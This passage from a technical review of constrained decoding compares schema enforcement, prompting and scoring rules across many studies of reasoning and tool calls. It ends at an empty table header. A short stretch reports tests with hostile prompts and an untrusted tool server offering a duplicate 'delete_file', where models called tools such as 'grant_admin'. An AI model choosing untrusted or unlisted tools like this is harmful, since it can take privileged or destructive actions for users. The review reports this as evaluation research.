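Spaces could also matter. IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft internet standard, states that they make no difference to a validator. But a model's tokens often include a leading space, so a rule about spaces can change which tokens the model can choose. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) warns that the same schema can give different outputs in different libraries for this reason. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) measured gains of 5% to 10% on classification tasks when models answered with tokens that begin with a space. Small models were the most sensitive to format.

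XGrammar allows any spacing by default, although an older version of vLLM's code includes a switch that turns this off. The reported effects are also much smaller than Ray's 43.5 points. Still, the duration is the only number in the calendar schema and the only value with a numerical limit. All the other values are quoted strings. A fault in how the software handled numbers would therefore affect only the duration.

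Two other possible differences, in temperature and software, look less likely to explain the wrong durations. A higher temperature in the enforced runs would have spread errors across all the fields. Ray's test program can run unconstrained modes on different software from constrained ones, but both calendar modes ran on a graphics processor and took almost the same time, 1.63 and 1.69 seconds per call.

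The field order or the handling of numbers seems the best guess, because either could affect the duration alone, but this is an inference from the pattern of errors. The wrong values would help to settle it, but Ray prints only one, 180. If most of the others were also 180, or had an extra digit, that would suggest a technical fault, while a wide spread of plausible lengths would suggest a confused model.

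A simple, direct test would be to feed the 200 prompted calls through the grammar, token by token, and see whether it accepts them. vLLM's code already contains a function for this. If the grammar accepted them all, the enforced run should reproduce them exactly, given greedy decoding, the same prompt and the same software. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) guarded against differences in the prompts with a test program that would not start unless they were identical to the last byte in all conditions. Lee also points out that a grammar determines where the output stops, so a comparison of two modes mixes that effect with the effect of blocking tokens. In the calendar test, stopping at a different place could hardly have changed a duration in the middle of the call.

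A developer who turned on enforcement would see the loss whatever its cause, because the library applies its own field order and number handling along with the mask. But it would be a mistake to cite the 43.5 points as the effect of blocking invalid tokens.

### Answering first and packaging later

Ray recommends letting the model solve the task freely and putting the answer into the required format afterwards, which the study calls delayed packaging. In the calendar test, delayed packaging scored 91.5%, the same as prompted JSON. The scores had to match because a program rewrote the prompted calls in the required form without running the model again. The result confirms that rewriting a correct call need not damage it, but this model's calls were already valid and needed no repair.

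A smaller study by Ray gives better evidence. Ray ran four small models on 20 questions of each kind, for a total of 400 outputs per mode. The wrong-but-valid rates below can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Mode | Valid | Right and usable | Wrong but valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted JSON | 70.0% | 24.5% | 45.5% |
| Enforced, answer only | 99.0% | 26.8% | 72.2% |
| Enforced, reasoning field and answer | 97.8% | 36.5% | 61.3% |
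| Reasoning first, packaging afterwards | 100.0% | 40.7% | 59.3% |

Delayed packaging gave the most correct answers, and a schema with a field for reasoning came second. Both let the models write out their reasoning before answering, so the gain over an answer-only schema may come as much from the extra reasoning as from the later formatting. Ray treats these figures as guidance for design because the samples are small.

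The best mode still produced more silent failures than prompted JSON, 59.3% against 45.5%. Prompted JSON got fewer answers right, but 30% of its outputs were invalid, so a parser would have rejected them.

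## Whether asking for a format or enforcing it causes the loss

Ray's calendar runs may have differed in their prompts as well as their decoding, so we can't tell from them which of the two caused the loss. Other researchers have tested the effects of prompts and decoding separately, mostly on mathematics and logic questions, and their results seem to contradict each other. Much of the contradiction arises because they score correct answers in malformed outputs differently.

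The dispute began in 2024, when Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that language models reason less accurately when they have to answer in a set format. The company dottxt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained runs was unfair.

### Three conflicting results

Lee and colleagues tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered in free text, then with a prompt that asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same prompt plus a mask. The formats had a place for reasoning before the answer. Across the six open-weight models (3 to 32 billion parameters), asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6.

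They also ran McNemar's test on 72 combinations of model, task and format, and accuracy changed significantly in 39. In 36 of those, the change was already there when the prompt merely asked for the format. In the other 3, it appeared only when the mask enforced the format.

Most of the closed models did better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average when the prompt asked for a format than in free text, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. Enforcing JSON didn't lower the three newer models' average scores either. But GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points when the mask enforced XML. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem, so its outputs were well-formed but useless. With the same prompt and mask, GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%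 and GPT-5.4-nano 29.5%, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reaches the opposite conclusion about open-weight models. Its experiment used 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and repeated each run with five random seeds.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
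| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON helped two of the models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 3.4 points. Enforcing it then lowered the three models' accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points, although the 4.4-point figure is noisy. A wrong setting in an earlier run created an effect larger than any in the table. Someone had left Qwen3-8B's thinking mode on, so the model ran out of tokens before it could answer, and its free-text accuracy was only 27.2%.

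Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcement never lowered scores on school mathematics or on joining the last letters of names. They kept the prompt and the required format the same with and without the mask, and counted an answer as right only if it came in that format. Where a model's outputs already parsed, enforcing the format alone changed little or nothing. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 75.6% on the letter task both ways. Where outputs did not parse, the gains could be large. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K, because only 0.2% of its JSON had parsed without the mask.

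A stricter schema sometimes corrected the content too. For questions about four names, Nguyen and colleagues required an answer of exactly four letters, and Llama 3 8B gained 17.4 points in one setup. In one case, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya", and under the stricter schema it answered "oyaa". Such a schema is possible only when the developer knows something about the right answer in advance.

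### The same model in all three studies

Qwen3-8B appears in all three studies, each time answering mathematics problems in JSON with its thinking mode off.

| Study | Problems | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Competition | 74.9% | 68.4% | −6.5 points |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | School | 95.1% | 93.9% | −1.2 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues | School | 56.7% | 90.9% | +34.2 points |

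Differences between models therefore can't be the whole explanation. Problem difficulty probably matters, because harder problems need more working and a required format tends to shorten it. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free-text answers, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most, and at the extremes this happened in more than 40% of cases. Some of those changes are noise, because they sampled at temperature 1 and took one answer per question.

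Averaging also hides part of the mask's effect. Lee and colleagues' figure of 1.6 points is an average across four formats and three subjects. For mathematics in JSON alone, their results work out to a loss of 6.6 points from the request and 4.3 from the mask. The request still causes the larger loss, but the mask's effect is no longer minor.

Nguyen and colleagues used a library called Litelines, while the open-weight models in the other two studies ran on vLLM, so the masks may have differed slightly.

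None of this comes close to explaining the 34-point gain, which comes from the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues' test counted every output that didn't parse as wrong. Only 62.6% of Qwen3-8B's outputs parsed without the mask, compared with 99.8% with it. In both cases, about nine in ten of the outputs that parsed were right.

In this case, nearly all the structural errors became correct answers. The wrong-but-valid rate rose only from about 6% to about 9%, far less than in Ray's main run. Qwen3-8B is several times larger than the models in that run, and Nguyen and colleagues' schema included a field for its reasoning.

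### How the scoring rule can reverse the result

Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, first with a prompt that asks for JSON and then with the same prompt and a mask that enforces it.

| | Right and valid | Right but malformed | Wrong but valid | Wrong and malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Enforced | 65 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

A lenient scorer counts a right answer anywhere in the output. Under it, enforcement lowers the score by 10 points, from 75% without the mask to 65% with it. A strict scorer counts a right answer only if the output is valid, so for the same outputs the score rises by 20 points, from 45% to 65%. The number of wrong but valid outputs rises from 15 to 35 with either scorer.

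Lee and colleagues score leniently, and the reversal is clear in one of their models, Olmo 3 7B. Without enforcement, 39.3% of its outputs were valid and 64.2% had the right answer. With enforcement, 91.2% were valid and 61.0% had the right answer, a loss of 3.2 points under lenient scoring. A strict scorer rejects invalid outputs, so it could have accepted at most 39.3% without enforcement. With enforcement, it would have accepted at least 52.2%, even if every invalid output had the right answer. Under strict scoring, enforcement would therefore have gained at least 12.9 points.

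Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the mask, but their evidence also depends on how answers are scored. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that Lee and colleagues also used. When right answers counted in any form, asking for JSON lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 9.4 to 27.6. Their main results count only valid outputs, and the table shows both.

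| Model size (parameters) | Requested, right in any form | Requested, right and valid | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 billion | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7 billion | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8 billion | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| 14 billion | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

If the prompts in the two tests were the same, nearly all the loss from the mask disappears under strict scoring. Four models gain slightly, one stays level and one loses 0.4 points. But on GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model still fell from 91.1% to 86.4% under enforcement when only valid outputs counted.

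The guarantee that masking cannot lower accuracy assumes strict scoring, so a lenient score can still fall. This may also explain the 25.3 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost in *Inference for Reasoning Models*. If the model tended to work through problems in prose and put the JSON at the end, a lenient scorer would have credited its unmasked answers, but the mask would have blocked the prose from the first token. In their own tests, Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern and JSON wrapped in code fences among the outputs that failed to parse. A fault in the grammar could also have caused Llama's loss.

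Even whether an output "contains the right answer" depends on the program that checks it. In another experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, three programs marked the same Qwen3-8B outputs, and the measured accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. When Lee and colleagues first marked MATH-500 with a program, they found that formats lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on average, but the program was missing right answers written in unfamiliar notation. When they had a language model compare the answers instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points.

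The right scoring rule depends on the application. If the application rejects any output its parser can't read, the user can't use a correct answer in malformed output, so strict scoring matches what the user gets. If the application strips code fences or can repair broken JSON, lenient scoring is closer to what the user gets.

Neither rule separates failures that a parser would catch from those it would miss. In one of Reddy and colleagues' examples, the model had to express a double infinite sum in terms of two known sums, *p* and *q*. With prompting alone, it reasoned correctly towards *p* − *q*, but the output broke off before the JSON was complete. Under the mask, it produced valid JSON with a false step in the middle and the answer *q* − *p*²/3. A strict scorer marks both outputs as failures, but a parser would have rejected only the first.

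Lee and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of how often enforcement turns structural errors into silent failures. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while lenient accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If valid and malformed outputs were equally likely to be right, the share of all outputs that were valid and correct would have risen from about 32% to 51%, and the share that were valid but wrong from about 24% to 41%. Slightly under half of the removed structural errors would then have become silent failures. That is a strong assumption, since Ray's malformed arithmetic answers were right much more often than the valid ones.

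### Why it helps to reason before formatting

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do more work if it writes more tokens before answering. A grammar that permits only "yes" or "no" makes the model answer in a single step. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a grammar permits only a finite set of answers, a model with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle.

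Deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links is probably outside this class. A suitable model can solve this problem by writing out intermediate steps, but it can't solve it under a grammar that allows only "yes" or "no" unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are the same. The proof does not cover grammars that allow infinitely many outputs, such as a schema with a free-text field of unlimited length, which could hold the reasoning.

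As a remedy, Banerjee and colleagues propose letting the model write its reasoning first and applying the grammar only to the answer. Their method, CRANE, uses a prompt with examples to get the model to put formulas between the markers `<<` and `>>`. The software turns the mask on when the opening marker appears and off after the closing marker, so the model can alternate between reasoning and formulas several times.

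They tested nine models on word problems whose answers are formulas. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

| Method | Correct | Formulas that parse |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once, no mask | 27% | 89% |
| Answer at once, with mask | 29% | 99% |
| Reason first, no mask | 29% | 82% |
| CRANE | 38% | 94% |

When the models answered at once, the mask changed their accuracy by −1 to +5 points, so blocking tokens did almost no damage by itself. CRANE scored highest for all nine models. It combines the benefit of reasoning with fewer broken formulas, but it also rejects formulas with variables that don't appear in the problem. Because that check concerns content, the format can't account for the whole gain.

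A reasoning field inside the JSON is sometimes a poor substitute for reasoning in ordinary text. Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning in such a field with reasoning in ordinary text followed by a JSON answer, using enforcement in both cases. On the letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% with the field and 71.0% with ordinary text, while Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the field (79.6%) than with ordinary text (76.4%). Developers therefore can't assume that adding a "reason" field will solve the problem for every model.

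Reddy and colleagues' draft-conditioned decoding separates the steps completely by having the model write an unmasked draft first. To check whether the gains came only from the extra tokens, they compared the method with ordinary masking at the same total number of tokens. On MATH-500, the gain shrank from 23.2 points to 3.4 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It fell from 13.8 to 9.4 for the 1-billion model and from 6.4 to 3.6 for the 8-billion model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra tokens, although the gains may also have shrunk because half of a small token budget is too little for a useful draft.

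The second step can introduce errors. In tests of four models, a correct draft led to a correct final answer only 73% to 84% of the time, and a wrong draft almost never did. Nearly all the final outputs were valid, so most of the correct answers lost in this step must have become well-formed wrong ones. Some of this loss may come from scoring, because the same answer can be written in several notations. Ray's delayed packaging avoided the risk in the calendar test by using a program instead of a model to rewrite the calls.

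Lee and colleagues got better results with two passes, in which the first prompt did not mention a format and the second asked the model to put its answer into one. Compared with answering directly in the format, this improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Two passes sometimes beat free text as well, with Qwen3-8B scoring about 7 points higher on the science questions, so the second pass must do more than recover the accuracy lost to formatting. It may give the model another chance to settle on an answer, or make the answer easier for the scoring program to find.

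Turning on a model's thinking mode, in which it reasons in a hidden passage before replying, gave a larger average gain of 9.2 points but was riskier, with accuracy falling significantly in 11 of the 72 comparisons. Although the prompt still included the request for the format, no more than 3% of the sentences in the hidden reasoning mentioned it. Both remedies use more tokens, since two passes roughly double the number and thinking adds a long passage before each answer.

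### A schema for self-criticism

Formatting rules can also affect how a model judges its own work. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) gave Qwen3-8B questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. After a wrong answer, the model had to diagnose its mistake and try again, up to five attempts in all. In one version, it wrote the diagnosis in free text. In the other, a mask forced it to choose one of five error types and add a rule for correcting the error. The types were reading the wrong passage, failing to link two facts, inventing a fact, drawing a wrong inference, and putting a correct answer in the wrong format.

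Accuracy was 50% with free-text criticism and 38% with the schema. Of the 100 questions, 23 went from right to wrong with the schema and 11 from wrong to right, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Zhou also chose the questions based on the free-text version's earlier results, so chance in those runs could bias the comparison in either direction.

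In the first round, the model attributed the failure to formatting in 96 of 100 diagnoses, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis on every attempt. On another question, it gave that diagnosis twice before correctly diagnosing that it had been reading the wrong paragraph. A validator would have accepted all of these diagnoses, because the mask guaranteed that they fitted the schema.

Zhou attributes this to the "cognitive load" of strict formatting rules, which supposedly leave the model too little capacity to find deeper mistakes. Janghoon Lee points out that Zhou proposed this mechanism without measuring it. There are simpler explanations. Zhou mentions that the checker relied on rigid string matching. A stray symbol could therefore make a right answer fail, so some of the formatting diagnoses may have been correct. The schema also listed "wrong format" among the options the model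 could choose. Running the same five options without a mask would show whether the mask contributed.

### From mathematics to tool calls

Almost all of these experiments test reasoning, but tool calls often require much less reasoning. To fill in Leo's meeting, a model mainly has to copy details from the request. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling. They studied formats that only affect how an answer looks, whereas a tool schema also restricts which tools and values the model can choose.

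The one direct comparison supports that warning. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3 points on school mathematics under enforcement but lost nothing on the book's tool-calling test, where its calls were already valid. Some tool calls require reasoning, such as turning "the Thursday after next" into a date. These are more like the mathematics problems, and a mask that applies from the first token could reduce their accuracy in the same way unless the model has already reasoned about the answer.

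## Which errors enforcement corrects, from small models to the strongest

A tool call can break its schema in more ways than an answer to a math problem. The model may name a tool that doesn't exist, leave out an argument, invent one, or write a number as text. Enforcement prevents all these errors, but whether the resulting call is correct depends mostly on whether the model had the right content and got only the form wrong.

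### Eight malformed outputs

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. The tasks included generating JSON objects, filling in a given schema, calling functions, and extracting data from texts such as a receipt and a business card. Each model did every task without enforcement, with Outlines, and with XGrammar, the last two being libraries that build masks. All runs used greedy decoding.

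| Model | Valid, no enforcement | Accuracy, no enforcement | Accuracy, Outlines | Accuracy, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Both libraries made every output valid, and accuracy rose for every model that had room to improve. But the study is smaller than the percentages suggest. Each model produced 14 outputs, so 78.6% valid means three were malformed, and the five models together produced only eight malformed outputs out of 70. Under XGrammar, the scores rose by the equivalent of eight tasks so, judging by the scores, all eight malformed outputs became correct and none became valid but wrong.

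The scoring provides limited evidence. Chavan wrote expected values only for the six function-calling and extraction tasks, so the scoring could hardly detect a wrong value in the other eight. For function calls, half the score depended on choosing the right function and half on including the required arguments, whatever their values.

Chavan also asked whether enforcement lets a small model catch up with a larger one. The 1-billion-parameter Llama with XGrammar scored 0.986, well above the 3-billion model without it. But the two models scored almost the same when neither used enforcement, so this comparison reflects the effect of enforcement more than the difference in size. Chavan concludes that the errors left under enforcement depend on model size, because the smallest model had the largest remaining gap (0.057). That gap amounts to one partly failed task, which is too little to establish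 a trend.

### A price, a missing field and a missing call

The study is more useful for its examples of what a mask can and can't correct. On the receipt task, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" or "$4.98", where the schema required a number. A mask makes the model start the price with a digit, and the model can copy the right digits from the receipt. With the mask, scores on this task rose from 0 to 1.

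Chavan counts missing fields as correctable too. The mask blocks the closing brace until the object contains every required field, so the model has to write a value for each. It will probably copy the value if the prompt contains it, and otherwise has to invent one.

The third kind of failure was a missing call. One request needed two calls, a web search and an email, but Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with and without enforcement. The schema allowed any list of at least one call, so the output was already valid and the mask did not change it. A schema requiring two calls would have forced a second one, but a developer would have to know in advance how many calls each request needs.

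A forced second call might not be very useful either. On the same request, Llama-3.2-1B with XGrammar got full marks for making both calls with every argument included, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

### Tools and arguments that do not exist

Wrong names are less predictable than wrong types. *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolDec, an early system for masking tool calls. It turns the available tools' documentation into a finite-state machine, a map of permitted steps in which a real tool name is followed by that tool's arguments.

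In one example, a user wants Chuck Norris memes for a game night. ToolLLM, a model fine-tuned to use tools, chose the right tool but got its name wrong, trying to call `gifs_from_humor_jokes_and_memes` instead of `search_gifs_from_humor_jokes_and_memes`. With ToolDec, it called the tool by its correct name.

Whether enforcement corrects such an error can depend on the names of the other tools, which here included `get_random_joke_from_world_of_jokes`. If the model's first token had been "g", a mask that checks names letter by letter would have allowed it and then left only that tool. The call would have been valid, but the user would have received a joke.

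On FuncQA, a set of 68 mathematics problems that models solve with arithmetic tools, most of the removed errors did not become right answers. Percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Model | Problems with syntax errors, before | Correct before | Correct with ToolDec |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 19 | 4 | 9 |
| ToolkenGPT | 19 | 7 | 9 |

ToolDec removed all the syntax errors. If each error had made the model fail the problem, on balance 14 of LLaMA's 19 errors and 17 of ToolkenGPT's 19 became wrong answers produced by well-formed calls. A FuncQA problem takes almost three calls on average, and one wrong call is enough to make the final answer wrong.

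ToolDec's best-known result is harder to interpret. On the ToolEval benchmark, Mistral-7B made syntax errors on more than 90% of tasks and completed none. With ToolDec, it completed between 26% and 51%, depending on the task set and search method. But a task counts as completed if the model reaches an answer within the step limit, whether or not the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues also shortened the tool descriptions in the prompt.

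### Where illegal web calls went

For their web-service experiments, Maninger and colleagues wrote 395 tasks, one for each operation that Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack offer to other programs. In one test, the model had to write the whole call, including the web address and the method (such as GET or POST). In the other, the prompt contained both, and the model only had to fill in the arguments.

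The first two columns below show results for the address and method in the first test. They are averages, calculated from the paper's tables, over the 16 models that produced runnable code both with and without enforcement. The last two columns show the paper's own averages for the second test. In both tests, the share of legal but wrong calls comes from subtraction.

| | Address and method, no enforcement | Address and method, enforced | Arguments, no enforcement | Arguments, enforced |
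|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 38% | 45% | 26% | 57% |
| Legal but wrong | 22% | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| Illegal | 31% | 0% | 39% | 0% |
| Code does not run | 8% | 19% | 2% | 15% |

Only about a fifth of the illegal addresses became correct. More than two fifths became real addresses for the wrong operation, and the remaining third became code that didn't run, which a developer would notice. Most of the calls with illegal arguments, however, became correct.

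The two tests required different knowledge. In the first, the prompt contained no documentation, so the model had to remember the address. An invented address often means the model doesn't know the service well, and a mask can only steer it to some address that exists. In the second, the list of permitted arguments was short and the task description contained the values. Models that used the right argument name in the first test gave it the right value 86% of the time even without enforcement. This is also why the share of entirely correct calls rose from 12% to 32% in the first test, although the share with the right address rose by only seven points.

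Legal but wrong arguments fell from 33% to 28%, even though a mask does not change valid calls under greedy decoding. The fall is probably due to a difference in definitions. Maninger and colleagues count a call as illegal if it contains an unlisted argument, but their mask also enforces required arguments and correct types. Some calls counted as legal therefore broke the full schema, and the mask corrected them.

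### "All of it" is not a number

Chavan calls type errors fully correctable, but this is true only if the text contains the right number. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, tried to provoke invalid calls from ten models with 60 ambiguous or malicious prompts. Each model was tested in two setups. In one, the provider's tool-use interface supplied the tool schemas. In the other, the prompt described the tools and the model replied with raw JSON.

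Across both, the models produced 168 type errors. In 21, the model had only put a number in quotation marks, such as an amount of "100", and a mask would correct that as it corrected the prices. The other 147 were genuine violations, such as an amount of "all of it". The model would need the account balance to turn that into the right number. A mask would make it write some number anyway, and a transfer that the validator would have stopped could go through with the wrong amount.

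The same prompts produced 34 calls to invented tools with raw JSON and only 3 through the tool-use interface. For at least some models, the experiment seems to compare two ways of presenting tools rather than output with and without a mask, although Iyer attributes the difference to enforcing the schema. Through the interface, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B still called tools outside the catalog, such as `grant_admin`, which a working mask would have made impossible. Llama-3.1-8B also produced faulty calls on 62% of prompts through the interface, compared with 55% with raw JSON.

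It also can't show how many invented calls became correct ones. The best response to many of the prompts was to make no call, and Claude Opus 4.8 made none on 70% of the prompts it received through the interface.

### What strong models still get wrong

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani and Rossow, 2026) gives one of the few counts of malformed outputs from recent frontier models. Three models classified 250 warnings about possible security flaws in published research code. Each model had to return a JSON record with fields for the label, the evidence, the reasoning and a recommendation. The label could be a real risk in some settings, a weakness worth fixing, or a false alarm. If a record failed the schema check, the software prompted the model to repair it.

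The table shows the runs in which the model received the relevant code in a single prompt.

| Model | Records repaired | No valid record even after repair | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0 | 0 | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 2 | 21.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 | 0 | 38.4% |

If enforcement leaves valid outputs unchanged, it could add at most 7 valid but wrong records for GLM-5.2 and none for GPT-5.6. In total, GLM-5.2 produced 96 wrong labels and GPT-5.6 produced 65. The outputs are classification records rather than tool calls, but they have about as many fields as a typical call, and a mask would work on them the same way.

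When the models could explore the code themselves over several steps, only one record needed repair, and that record, from Claude Sonnet 5, stayed invalid. Wrong labels fell to 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 14.0% for GPT-5.6 but rose to 44.0% for GLM-5.2. Rani and Rossow found that GLM-5.2 sometimes labelled a warning as a weakness worth fixing after reasoning that the warning had no meaningful security relevance. A schema check accepts such a record because the label is one of the allowed values.

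Breakdowns of tool-call failures support the same conclusion, although they divide errors differently. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, lists seven common types. A schema can rule out four of them: invented functions, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and invalid formatting. It can't rule out wrong values, and it usually can't rule out too few calls or repeated calls. The review also describes a test in which models averaged 77.5 errors in the number of calls when they used a dedicated function-calling mode, compared with 21 when they followed a prompt. That difference can't be attributed to masking, because function-calling modes also change the prompt and rely on special training.

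*Agent Seer* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates test scenarios, including tool calls, from tool specifications. Its evaluation classifies 360 records with faulty arguments by their worst problem. In 223 of them, that problem is a wrong value. In 58, it is a wrong type, a wrong name or a missing argument. Another 35 have values in the wrong format, which a schema might or might not catch. So a mask could have affected between about a sixth and about a quarter of these failures.

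*ToolWeaver* (2026) tests a model specialised in choosing tools and attributes 71% to 95% of failures to the wrong tool. The paper undercounts structural errors because it records a call with both the wrong tool and broken arguments only as a wrong-tool failure.

### Three effects of a better model

The idea that enforcement does less harm in stronger models combines three separate quantities. Let *S* now be the share of outputs that are malformed without enforcement, and *r* the fraction of those that enforcement turns, on balance, into correct ones. The earlier formula for the rise in the wrong-but-valid rate then becomes

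*S* × (1 − *r*).

The third quantity is the wrong-but-valid rate before enforcement, which this rise adds to.

*S* has clearly fallen. In the 2023 tests by Zhang and colleagues, Mistral-7B made syntax errors on more than 90% of ToolEval tasks and GPT-4 on 2% to 5%. The three 2026 models that Rani and Rossow tested returned malformed records in at most 2.8% of cases. The tasks differ, so these figures can't be plotted as a single trend. At a rate of 2.8% or lower, enforcement would add fewer than three percentage points of errors of meaning, even at the worst value of *r*. With a weak model that breaks the schema 30% of the time, it would add 15 points even if half of the forced calls were right.

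However, a model with a low *S* in one setting can have a higher one in another. Under Iyer's hostile prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 broke the type rules on 8 of 60 attempts when it wrote raw JSON. An unfamiliar set of tools can have the same effect. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after several tools were merged into one, models often kept calling the original tools by name. When the software executed what these calls evidently meant instead of rejecting them, success rose by 38 points for Qwen3-4B and by 69 points for the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had made more calls that were right in meaning but wrong in form.

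There is less reason to think that *r* rises with capability. The table compares the net fraction of removed errors that became correct, and includes Nguyen and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B on school mathematics.

| Test | Malformed or illegal before | Fraction that became correct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 small tasks, models up to 4B (Chavan) | 11% | All, as scored |
| School mathematics, Qwen3-8B (Nguyen and colleagues) | 37% | About nine tenths |
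| Arguments for a given web address (Maninger and colleagues) | 39% | About four fifths |
| Arithmetic tools, LLaMA (Zhang and colleagues) | 28% | About a quarter |
| Web address and method (Maninger and colleagues) | 31% | About a fifth |
| Arithmetic tools, ToolkenGPT (Zhang and colleagues) | 28% | About a tenth |

The highest fraction comes from some of the smallest models and the lowest from a model with 33 billion parameters, although that model is also the oldest kind. A model's size seems to matter less than whether it could find or work out the right content. Maninger and colleagues found no clear pattern between size and the benefit of enforcement. In their tables, though, the largest model in each of the five families that allow a comparison gained the least in choosing the address and method. DeepSeek-Coder 33B lost six points and Code Llama 70B lost two, because about a fifth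 of their code no longer ran.

One possible reason is that as a model improves, it stops making careless format errors on easy requests, so the malformed calls that remain come from requests it doesn't understand. Enforcing a valid format would rarely make those calls correct. In that case *r* would fall as *S* fell, and the total rise could still shrink. This is a guess, because no experiment has yet measured *r* and *S* on the same tool calls across a range of model sizes that includes frontier models.

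Semantic errors that existed before enforcement disappear more slowly than structural ones. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models, each using its native tool-call format, on 256 conversations based on how real users behave. Each conversation had four tasks, and users packed several requests into one message, left out details they had mentioned earlier, and switched between giving tasks and chatting. No model completed all four tasks in more than 15% of conversations. GPT-5 completed 49.1% of individual tasks, fewer than ToolACE2-8B, a small model specialised in tool use (54.6%). Scores were also mostly between 40% and 65% on tasks that needed only one tool call, which suggests that the models often misread what the user wanted. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

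Connecting more tools creates more errors of this kind. Iyer also merged tools from several servers into one list, as agents do under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Some servers offered tools with the same name, and one untrusted server offered its own `delete_file` alongside the trusted server's. Claude Opus 4.8 produced faulty calls on 57% of these prompts, and Iyer's ten models together chose an ambiguous or untrusted tool 114 times. All of those tools existed, so a mask built from the merged list would have allowed the calls.

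## A tool router that should sometimes decline

A mask built from a list of real tools still lets a model call one of them when none fits the request. The model should then abstain, which means declining to call any tool. Without a mask, a model with no good answer may write something that no parser can read, which at least shows that something went wrong, but a mask forces it to give a valid answer. Janghoon Lee measured how often that answer is right.

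### Ten tools or "None"

Janghoon Lee tested models as routers, whose only job is to pick a tool. The router reads a request and descriptions of ten tools, and must answer with one tool's name or "None". The requests come from MetaTool, a benchmark that pairs each request with two lists of ten tools. One list includes a suitable tool, and the other has ten different tools that don't fit. Lee drew 200 requests and used both lists for each, so the same requests appear in the cases where a tool fits and the cases where none does.

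Each model answered under three conditions, and the prompt always told it to answer "None" if no tool fit. In the free condition, it could write up to 256 tokens and explain its choice. In the stopped condition, the software cut it off at the end of the first line. In the restricted condition, it also had only one line, and a mask permitted only the ten tool names and "None", so it could still decline.

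Three Qwen3 models answered every request five times. The table gives the share of correct answers in English.

| Model size (parameters) | No tool fits: free | Stopped | Restricted | A tool fits: free | Stopped | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
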